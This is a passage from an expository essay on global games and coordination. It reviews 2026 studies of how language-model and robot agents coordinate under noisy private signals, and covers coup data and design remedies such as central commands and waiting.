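3. If every investor used this cutoff, the chance of 16 or fewer redemptions would be about 2%.

The cutoff formula also omits a small correction for the fact that fewer investors redeem when θ is high, which is also when staying pays most. Including this correction lowers the cutoff to about 0.569 and the expected number of redemptions to 20 or 21, and raises the chance of seeing 16 or fewer to about 5%.

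The result is lower than expected but could be due to chance. A single round is not enough to locate the cutoff, since 16 redemptions are compatible at the 95% level with any common cutoff between about 0.53 and 0.57, including 0.558, the cutoff of an investor that expects the others to toss coins. The round does show that the reasoning had converged on cutoffs. Anand and colleagues attribute the split between staying and redeeming entirely to the investors' different signals, but to check this we would need to see each investor's signal alongside its choice.

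The averages over three rounds at each value of θ are stronger evidence, and they follow the predicted curve closely, but few of them help locate the cutoff. With errors of up to 0.05, only four of the 25 values of θ are close enough to 0.572 for signals to fall on both sides of it, and with errors of up to 0.01, only one is.

Anand and colleagues also varied the fund's cost of selling its assets. In theory, higher costs raise the cutoff and lead to more redemptions that leave everyone worse off. The language models' choices closely matched this prediction at both noise levels. This is some evidence that the models calculated their answers, since a model that had memorized one cutoff would not have adjusted it to the costs.

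### Solving the game or recognizing it

The prompt with private signals resembles a textbook exercise because it specifies the prior, the distribution of the errors and their independence. In some of the reasoning texts, the models identified the situation as a global game. They may have recognized a known problem and applied its standard solution. Language models also apply textbook theory in other games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 games based on theories of international relations. When the models knew which round would be the last, they often cited backward induction in their private logs, the standard method of reasoning from the final round to the first.

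Anand and colleagues reply that their investors were not "stochastic parrots", a term for language models that merely recombine text from their training data. They argue that identical prompts would not have produced such different beliefs if the models had retrieved a known solution.

Anand and colleagues also tested two other prompts. One removed the fund and described an abstract choice between actions A and B. The other told the story in ordinary language without equations, so the investors had to work out the payoffs themselves. With both prompts, the models still failed to coordinate between the bounds. The story gave about the same results as the original prompt, while the abstract version led to fewer redemptions because more investors expected the others to stay. They suggest that training on human feedback makes language models averse to risk and that mentioning money brings this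 out, but they did not test the idea.

Both arguments are weaker than they look because they concern the game with a known θ. That game has several equilibria in the textbook analysis, so a model that relied on the textbook could also arrive at different beliefs. Only the private-signal game has a single standard solution, and Anand and colleagues did not try the other prompts there. They suggest testing the story prompt with private signals as a follow-up, and expect beliefs to vary more if the prompt doesn't explain how the signals arise.

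To play well, a model that recognizes the game and knows the textbook method must still average the payoff from staying over 30 possible numbers of redemptions to get 0.572. A more decisive test would change the game so that the standard solution no longer applies. For example, the prompt could say all 30 investors receive the same signal, in which case many cutoffs are equilibria. If a model still gave 0.572 as the only possible answer, it would be repeating the textbook solution.

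How much the agents are told matters more for real decisions. Two agents choosing a data format would seldom be told the distribution of θ and of their partner's errors, so the results with private signals apply best to agents with a complete description of the game. All the language-model investors were copies of the same model, so it is also unclear how far the results extend to other models.

### Stated beliefs and choices

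The explanation for the different choices relies on the text the models wrote before answering, but a model's statements about its beliefs can be a poor guide to the information it has. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared what models said about hidden facts in a game, what could be read from their internal activity, and what they did.

Sobotka and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of games. In the simplest, a model played repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed strategy and had to infer that strategy from past rounds. The others were a form of poker and a word game in which one player secretly lacks information that the rest share. To read the models' internal activity, they trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models that predict a hidden fact from the numbers inside the network.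 They also asked the language models directly about the same facts.

In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. The exception was the secret word in the word game, where Sobotka and colleagues had to use a different kind of probe. A trained probe could work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check this, they trained equally simple predictors on the information in the prompt alone. These predictors did nearly as well as the probes only at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past actions, and did much worse on harder questions, such as finding the game's equilibrium.

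The models also made poor use of what they had inferred. If they had chosen the best action given the beliefs the probes detected, they would have earned more in about 95% of games. Adding those beliefs to the prompt affected their choices more than the internal activity did, but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

This calls for caution about the beliefs that Anand and colleagues extracted, but does not directly refute them. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues told the models to reply with only the letter of an action, whereas the fund investors wrote long calculations first and made choices consistent with the beliefs in their texts. It is uncertain whether those beliefs caused the choices or justified choices the model was already inclined to make. Anand and colleagues regard reasoning written before the decision as less prone to this problem than answers to later questions.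 They could test this further by editing the stated belief partway through the text and checking whether the choice changes.

### Copies that choose once and know the payoffs

In the fund game with a known θ, the investors did not know what kind of players they faced. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each model that the other players were running the same model. They tested 13 models in about 53,000 one-shot games without messages. Two were commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the other 11 were much smaller models that anyone can download.

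The two-player tests covered seven kinds of games with 2 to 10 actions. Sinishaw and colleagues changed the order of the action labels from trial to trial so that two copies could not succeed just by both choosing the first option. They scored each pair's joint payoff on a scale from −1, the worst possible outcome, to +1, the best. A score of 0 means the pair did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, in which both players follow the same strategy.

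A positive score is a low standard and does not rule out over-caution. In the matching version of the data-format game, when both agents know that θ is 1.5, each agent in the worst symmetric equilibrium switches with probability 40% and gets 0.6 on average. Two agents that always kept the old format would get 1 each and score 0.44, even though they passed up the better format.

Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of them and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the rest. Some small models also did well in the stag hunt and in games where both players gain from contributing. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in these games, where two copies of a model do well if they reason and choose alike.

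The same similarity causes failures when the players need to choose different actions. In those games, several small models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible outcome, because both copies tended to find the same argument for the same action. With two actions, they could have scored about 0 by tossing separate coins. The two commercial models still did well, so copies do not always fail this way. Model size did not explain the differences among the smaller models.

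Sinishaw and colleagues then put the 11 small models into games between two teams of two or three copies each. With two actions, most of the models scored below 0 in several kinds of games, including the one that rewarded the teams for making similar choices. With three actions, nearly all scores were negative. The models did best in a game that gave a reward only if enough members of each team took a certain action, as in the data exchange. With two actions, all of them scored above 0 in this game, but with three, their scores fell to between −0.02 and 0.24. Because of the cost, the two commercial models did not play the team games, so these results don't show how strong models would do in larger groups.

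### Focal points among language models

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models find focal points as Schelling's students did. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, they gave more than 20 models the questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offered several answers. Participants either picked any answer, guessed what another person would pick, or tried to choose the same answer as a partner.

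The measure of success is the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of available answers, so random choice scores about 1. The language models scored higher than people when the instruction was simply to pick an answer, probably because the models' answers vary less. Their lead was smaller when the task was to guess or to coordinate. The models were still competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, where the models tended to choose central options and people also used cultural cues.

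Aharon and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120B at three levels of reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not help coordination and sometimes made it worse. The model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. Because the options were in random order, two copies that both choose the first can give different answers. Choosing this way means relying on the order in one's own prompt as if everyone could see it, much as some people in the sunspot experiments followed private random signals.

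With a small change to the prompt, asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or surpassed people on both sets of questions. Asking for the most salient option had little effect. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often than models from different families.

These results help explain why the fund investors disagreed when θ was known. Both "stay because that is best for everyone" and "redeem because it is safe" are plausible focal points, and investors cannot work out which one the others will choose by reasoning further. Private signals gave the investors a common method for choosing.

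### Groups that adjust over several rounds

A group that fails on its first attempt can sometimes correct itself. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied this with a game called Group Binary Search. Each player submits a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. Players never see each other's numbers. After each round they all receive the same feedback, which is either the size and direction of the error or only its direction.

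The players share a goal, and the feedback is accurate and public. The difficulty is dividing the correction among them. Suppose three players are 30 below the target. If each adds 30, the sum ends up 60 too high. If each then subtracts 60, it is 120 too low. The group would succeed if one player made the whole correction while the others kept their numbers, but the players can't tell from the feedback which of them that should be.

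Maini and colleagues compared existing data from people with results from four language models in groups of the same sizes. The table shows the average number of rounds needed to solve a game, counting unsolved games as 15 rounds. The last column gives the range across models and prompts when all the players in a group used the same model.

| Group size and feedback | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
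| 2–3 players, size of error | 4.3 | 5.0 to 11.3 |
| 4–7 players, size of error | 8.7 | 8.1 to 15.0 |
| 10–17 players, size of error | 11.1 | 11.6 to 15.0 |
| 2–3 players, direction only | 9.3 | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| 4–7 players, direction only | 10.8 | 7.6 to 12.5 |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 12.9 | 12.4 to 14.6 |

Language models did worse than people in some conditions, but every model beat people in the smallest groups when feedback gave only the direction of the error. People benefited much more than the models when feedback also gave the size of the error, and some models did worse with this information.

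Averaged over conditions, groups of language models corrected 139% of the error from one round to the next and so overshot the target, while groups of people corrected about 77%. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No language model ever did this. People also finished about 0.6 to 0.9 rounds sooner with each successive game, whereas the models' results stayed roughly flat.

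Mixing different models in one group made their behavior more varied but did not improve the results. Variety helps only if the players take on complementary roles, such as one adjusting while the others wait.

Reinforcement learning can change this behavior. Maini and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-14B for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason, and the probability of keeping a number rose from near 0% to near 100% during training. Groups often did best with versions of the model from the middle of training, since a group whose members never change their numbers can't correct an error.

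The comparison used models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, and newer models may behave differently. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, was among the better players, but in the smallest groups it still needed more rounds than people did when both knew the size of the error.

### False public reports

Agents can also coordinate by watching what others have done, but this depends on accurate reports. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, had groups of language models play a stag hunt in which they chose one after another and saw the earlier players' reports. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models. The risky action, stag, paid 4 if enough players chose it and nothing otherwise. The safe action, hare, always paid 2.

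The program secretly assigned some of the agents to be corrupted and reversed every choice they made, both in the public record and in the calculation of payoffs. The same model wrote a justification for each reversed choice. All the agents were prompted to consider whether they trusted the others' reports, but they were not told that choices could be reversed.

Liu and colleagues focus on groups of five that needed three stag choices. These groups succeeded in 97% of rounds with one corrupted agent but in only 12% with four. If the program had counted the agents' original choices, the groups with four corrupted agents would have succeeded in 78% of rounds. Most of the drop therefore came directly from the program's reversals rather than from changes in what the agents chose. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one stag choice remains, whatever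 the agents believe about each other.

The agents' own choices changed less. Agents whose choices were not reversed chose stag less often as corruption increased, and more often when more of the earlier reports were of stag. Their decisions matched a cutoff rule 83% to 85% of the time. The rule is to estimate the others' probability of choosing stag from the reports, and to choose stag if the estimate is above a cutoff, which is about 39% for five players who need three stag choices. The models may not have calculated such an estimate, because an agent that nearly always chose stag would also often match the rule when most reports were of stag.

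With three or four corrupted agents, these agents earned an average of 1.70 and 1.44 per turn, respectively, less than the 2 they would have received by always choosing hare. They were too willing to risk choosing stag, whereas players in most of the other experiments were too cautious. But the games lasted at most four rounds, so the agents had little opportunity to learn that stag kept failing.

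The experiment cannot isolate the effect of misleading information on coordination, because the program changed the reports and the actions together. It also lacked matching groups of five without corruption. To measure the effect of false information alone, Liu and colleagues suggest falsifying only the reports and carrying out the original choices.

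## AI and engineered systems that resemble the game

Researchers designed the fund game and the currency attacks in earlier sections to fit the theory. A case from outside the laboratory fits only if it meets three conditions.

1. An action pays only if enough agents take it.
2. Each agent estimates the value of that action separately, so their estimates differ.
3. The agents must choose before they can compare estimates or see what the others have done.

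If the first condition fails, a mismatch does no harm. If the second fails because all the agents read the same number, they no longer mismatch near a shared cutoff, but several outcomes become possible again. If the third fails, a single message may prevent a mismatch.

Automated trading meets the first condition during a run or a currency attack, but it only partly meets the other two, because traders see the same prices, which carry information about what other traders are doing. Robots that work without contact with each other come closer to meeting all three.

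### Robots that judge a task's difficulty

Messages between robots use battery power and can interfere with each other in a large group. Robots that sense a task and decide alone avoid both problems. *On the coordination efficiency of strategic multi-agent robotic teams* (Vasconcelos and Touri, 2023) models such a group as a global game. A server knows the difficulty of a task, θ, and a gateway sends it to each robot over its own noisy channel. Each robot then decides whether to engage in the task.

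A robot that stays out gets a payoff of 0. In the simplest case, a robot that engages gets the share of robots that engage, minus θ. Lower signals now favor engaging, so a robot engages if its signal is below its cutoff. When θ is below 0, engaging is better even for a robot that engages alone. When θ is above 1, staying out is better even if all the other robots engage. When θ is between 0 and 1 and everyone knows its value, "all engage" and "all stay out" are both equilibria.

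Vasconcelos and Touri compare two policies.

- Under the equilibrium policy, each robot considers both how hard the task probably is and how many others will engage.
- Under the certainty-equivalent policy, each robot makes its best estimate of θ and treats it as exact. It engages if the estimate is below 1/2, which is the equilibrium cutoff when signals are extremely accurate.

They also propose a measure called coordination efficiency, the average probability that a robot makes the same choice as an omniscient agent that sees θ and engages if θ is below 1/2. They find that the equilibrium policy earns more on average but has a lower coordination efficiency, which they call counter-intuitive.

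For example, suppose there are very many robots, θ follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their signals also have a standard deviation of 1. A robot's best estimate of θ is then half its signal.

1. Under the certainty-equivalent policy, a robot engages if half its signal is below 1/2, so the cutoff is 1.
2. Under the equilibrium policy, a robot at the cutoff must expect the share of others that engage to equal its estimate of θ. This happens at a signal of about 1.44, where both are about 0.72.

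The table compares the two policies with a third, under which robots engage whatever they read.

| | Equilibrium | Certainty-equivalent | Always engage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 1.44 | 1.00 | none |
| Coordination efficiency | 77.6% | 78.7% | 69.1% |
| Same choice as an omniscient agent with a cutoff of 1 | 85% | 82% | 84% |
| Two robots choose alike | 81% | 75% | 100% |
| Average payoff | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

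The result follows from how Vasconcelos and Touri define coordination efficiency. A robot scores well if it correctly guesses whether θ is below 1/2, and its best guess is whichever side of 1/2 its estimate falls on. This is the certainty-equivalent policy, so no other policy based on the same signal can score higher. Vasconcelos and Touri also derive an upper limit for all policies from Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a fact from noisy data. In this example the limit is about 84%, well above the 78.7% that robots can reach.

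The omniscient agent is also too cautious. It stays out when θ is 0.7, although every robot would get 0.3 if all engaged. In their later work on Poisson signals, Vasconcelos and Touri use omniscient agents that choose the equilibrium with the best payoff, which here means a cutoff of 1. By that standard, the equilibrium policy does better than the certainty-equivalent one.

Coordination efficiency also does not show whether the robots coordinate. Robots that always engage never mismatch and earn the most, yet they have the lowest efficiency. They do well because most tasks in this example are easy, and the policy would fail if hard tasks were common. Always engaging is also not an equilibrium, since a self-interested robot with a very high signal would stay out. But an engineer who can program all the robots does not need an equilibrium and should compare average payoffs instead.

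### Several tasks and radio channels

In *Strategic multi-task coordination over regular networks of robots*, Wei and Vasconcelos (2022) study robots that must choose between two tasks, neither of which has a guaranteed payoff. Each robot gets a noisy signal of how difficult each task is. Its payoff is the share of its neighbors in a network that choose the same task, minus a penalty that rises with the task's difficulty.

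If the robots knew both difficulties, everyone choosing the first task and everyone choosing the second could both be equilibria. With 100 robots that have ten neighbors each, both are equilibria whenever the difficulties differ by less than 10. Wei and Vasconcelos prove that when the robots have noisy signals and almost no prior information, it is an equilibrium for each robot to choose the task that looks easier. For a robot that gets equal signals, each neighbor is equally likely to choose either task, so the robot has no reason to prefer one.

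Neighbors still choose different tasks at times when the tasks are similarly hard. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and one task is harder by 1. A robot then chooses the easier task 76% of the time, and two neighbors choose the same task about 64% of the time. If the tasks are equally hard, neighbors choose the same one only half the time, like two firms in the matching version when θ is exactly at their cutoff.

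The simple rule, which compares a weighted sum of a robot's two signals with a cutoff, may fail when the robots have useful prior information. Even if a robot's neighbors follow this rule, the robot's best reply may be a more complicated one, in which the weight of one signal depends on the value of the other. Wei and Vasconcelos therefore offer an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium only among weighted-sum rules, which are easy for a small robot to compute.

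The paper on robots compares its model with earlier work by Krishnamurthy, who used global games to coordinate a large number of cognitive radios (radios that choose their own channels). The radios use a rule similar to the robots', but each radio starts on one channel and decides whether to stay or move, whereas the robots start without a task. Radios may meet the first condition only up to a point, because a channel becomes congested when too many share it.

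### Letting agents wait

An engineer can also relax the third condition. In *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026) add a second stage to the robots' game. Robots that engage immediately get the full payoff. The others see how many have engaged and can then join, but their payoff is multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1.

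In a very large group, the share of robots that engage early reveals θ exactly. Suppose the errors in the robots' signals have a standard deviation of 1, and robots engage at once if their signal is below 0.47. If 40% engage, θ must be about 0.72, because that is the only difficulty at which 40% of the signals fall below 0.47. The robots that waited now know that the task is worthwhile if everyone joins. In a small group, the share gives only a rough estimate of θ because it also depends on chance in the signals.

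The table uses Park and colleagues' formulas with a discount factor of 0.8. If every robot knew θ and engaged whenever it was below 1, the average payoff would be 1.08.

| Standard deviation of signal error | Payoff without waiting | Payoff with waiting | Share that engages at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 63% |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 64% |

Waiting helps in the first case but hurts in the second. When signals are very noisy and waiting is impossible, the robots nearly ignore their signals, and more than 99% engage because the average task is easy. If they can wait, over a third do so, and those that join late lose a fifth of their payoff.

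Park and colleagues prove that, at any noise level, the option to wait raises the average payoff if the discount is steep enough. Few robots wait when the discount is that steep, but those that join late still raise the payoff of those that engaged early. The option also helps at any discount if the signals are accurate enough.

The effect of noise matters because someone else may control the noise. Park and colleagues mention a cyber-attacker trying to disrupt robots in a smart warehouse. In this example, an attacker who raised the standard deviation from 1 to 2.5 would make the option to wait harmful instead of helpful.

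In the second stage, the waiting robots know θ, but staying out can still be an equilibrium. These results depend on Park and colleagues' assumption that the robots choose the equilibrium with the higher payoff. The assumption is reasonable for robots with common programming, but it rules out over-caution at that stage. The language-model investors of Anand and colleagues also knew θ exactly, and they split between the two actions. Such agents might wait, learn θ, and still fail to coordinate.

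### Field evidence from coups and financial runs

Coups seem to meet the three conditions better than most engineered systems do. A coup succeeds only if enough people join, each of them has to judge how strong the regime is, and sharing those judgments is dangerous. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a global game to data on coups in about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Of about 10,800 country-years, 839 had at least one coup attempt, and 376 of those had a successful one.

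The setup is the regime-change game described earlier, except that anyone who joins a failed coup loses 1 and anyone who joins a successful one gains b. We would most like to know σ, the standard deviation of the errors in the private signals, but we cannot infer it from attempts and outcomes alone.

1. If the signals are almost exact, the regime falls when θ is below b/(1 + b). For example, the threshold is 1/2 when b is 1.
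2. Noisier signals change this threshold and therefore the proportion of coups that succeed.
3. A change in the average strength of regimes can have the same effect on that proportion. An observer who sees only successes and failures cannot tell the two explanations apart.

The size of each coup provides the missing information, because almost exact signals lead either nearly everyone or nearly nobody to join, while noisier signals lead some people to join and others to stay out. Baker and colleagues had no direct counts of participants, so they used descriptions in the data. They assumed less than 10% participation for coups described as conspiratorial and more than 90% for those described as popular.

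| Type of coup | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Popular | 11 | 71 |

In the version of the model without explanatory variables, the estimate of σ is about 1.02. The unit is the standard deviation of regime strength around its average, so a typical participant's error is about as large as the variation in strength. Such a participant should weight its own signal and its prior information about equally. The estimate is well below 2.51, the value above which the model could have several equilibria.

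This number depends heavily on the middle row, which contains two thirds of the coups. That row would be nearly empty if signals were almost exact, so the model can fit the data only if the signals have large errors. But a coup can fall into the row simply because it was neither a small conspiracy nor a popular movement, so being in that row is weak evidence of how many people joined. The number also depends on the cutoffs of 10% and 90%. By a rough calculation, with cutoffs of 25% and 75%, σ would have to be about 1.9 to produce the same number of intermediate cases. Baker and colleagues say that their categories only rank coups by size and that σ is a relative measure of how well informed participants are.

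The study also assumes that participants play the global-game equilibrium, so it does not test whether they do. Its estimate shows only how noisy the signals must have been if the theory is right.

Over-caution is even harder to see in these data. If a group of officers would all have gained from a coup, but each held back for fear that the others would hold back, the data contain no attempt. The model cannot detect such cases because it assumes that people attempt a coup whenever a successful one would benefit them, however strong the regime is.

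Data on financial runs present a similar problem, since records of withdrawals don't show what investors believed. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of such runs. Schroth and co-authors (2014) estimated a model of debt runs from the crisis in asset-backed commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing. Cipriani and co-authors (2024) used detailed payment data to identify bank runs and separate the effect of banks' weakness from that of depositors' coordination.

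AI agents could leave much better evidence. In the data-format game, each firm could record its agent's estimate of θ before the agent chose a format, and later compare it with the format's actual value. If the estimates fell on opposite sides of a common cutoff, noise would explain the mismatch. If both were well above 1 and one agent still kept the old format, the cause would be a different cutoff or different beliefs about the partner. Investigators could not distinguish these explanations if the log contained only the two choices. They would also have to check that the agents could not exchange messages.

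### Ways to avoid the problem

A central controller can often remove the need for separate decisions. In Vasconcelos and Touri's robot game, the server already has θ, so the gateway could send a one-bit command instead of a number. Suppose it sends the command to engage whenever θ is below 1, and each robot independently misreads the command 1% of the time. Two robots then choose alike 98% of the time, compared with 81% in equilibrium, and the average payoff rises from 0.92 to about 1.06. Even self-interested robots should obey, because each expects nearly all the others to obey.

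Sending the robots a more accurate θ would help less than having a controller command them. As the errors in θ shrink, the equilibrium cutoff approaches 1/2, and the robots stay out of tasks with difficulties between 1/2 and 1. Their average payoff approaches 1.04, compared with 1.08 under a perfectly reliable command. However, if the controller fails or misestimates θ, all the robots fail together, and rival firms may not agree to share a controller.

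Agents that can exchange reliable and honest messages often don't need a controller. But the messages may arrive too late if the agents must act within a fraction of a second.

Repeated contact helps even without messages, as the 16-round lever game of Anwar and colleagues showed. Suppose the two firms choose a format every night and both see the result the next morning. They could agree that after any mismatch, both will keep the old format until a new version comes out. They would then mismatch at most once per version. Keeping the old format loses them little if the mismatch occurred because θ was close to 1, since the two formats are then worth nearly the same. But this agreement cannot prevent the first mismatch, so it does not help with a decision that agents make only once and cannot reverse.

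A fixed tie-breaking rule can move the cutoff without preventing agents from landing on opposite sides of it. Suppose both agents agree to keep the old format whenever their signal is within 0.1 of 1. This moves the cutoff for switching from 1 to 1.1. If one agent reads 1.09 and the other reads 1.11, they still choose different formats.

A tie-breaking rule works if it depends on something that both agents read the same way. For example, they could agree to switch on the first day of the next month, or to follow an industry body's published recommendation. The date doesn't depend on θ, so the agents might switch to a worse format. The recommendation can take θ into account, but both agents would rely on one estimate and share its error.
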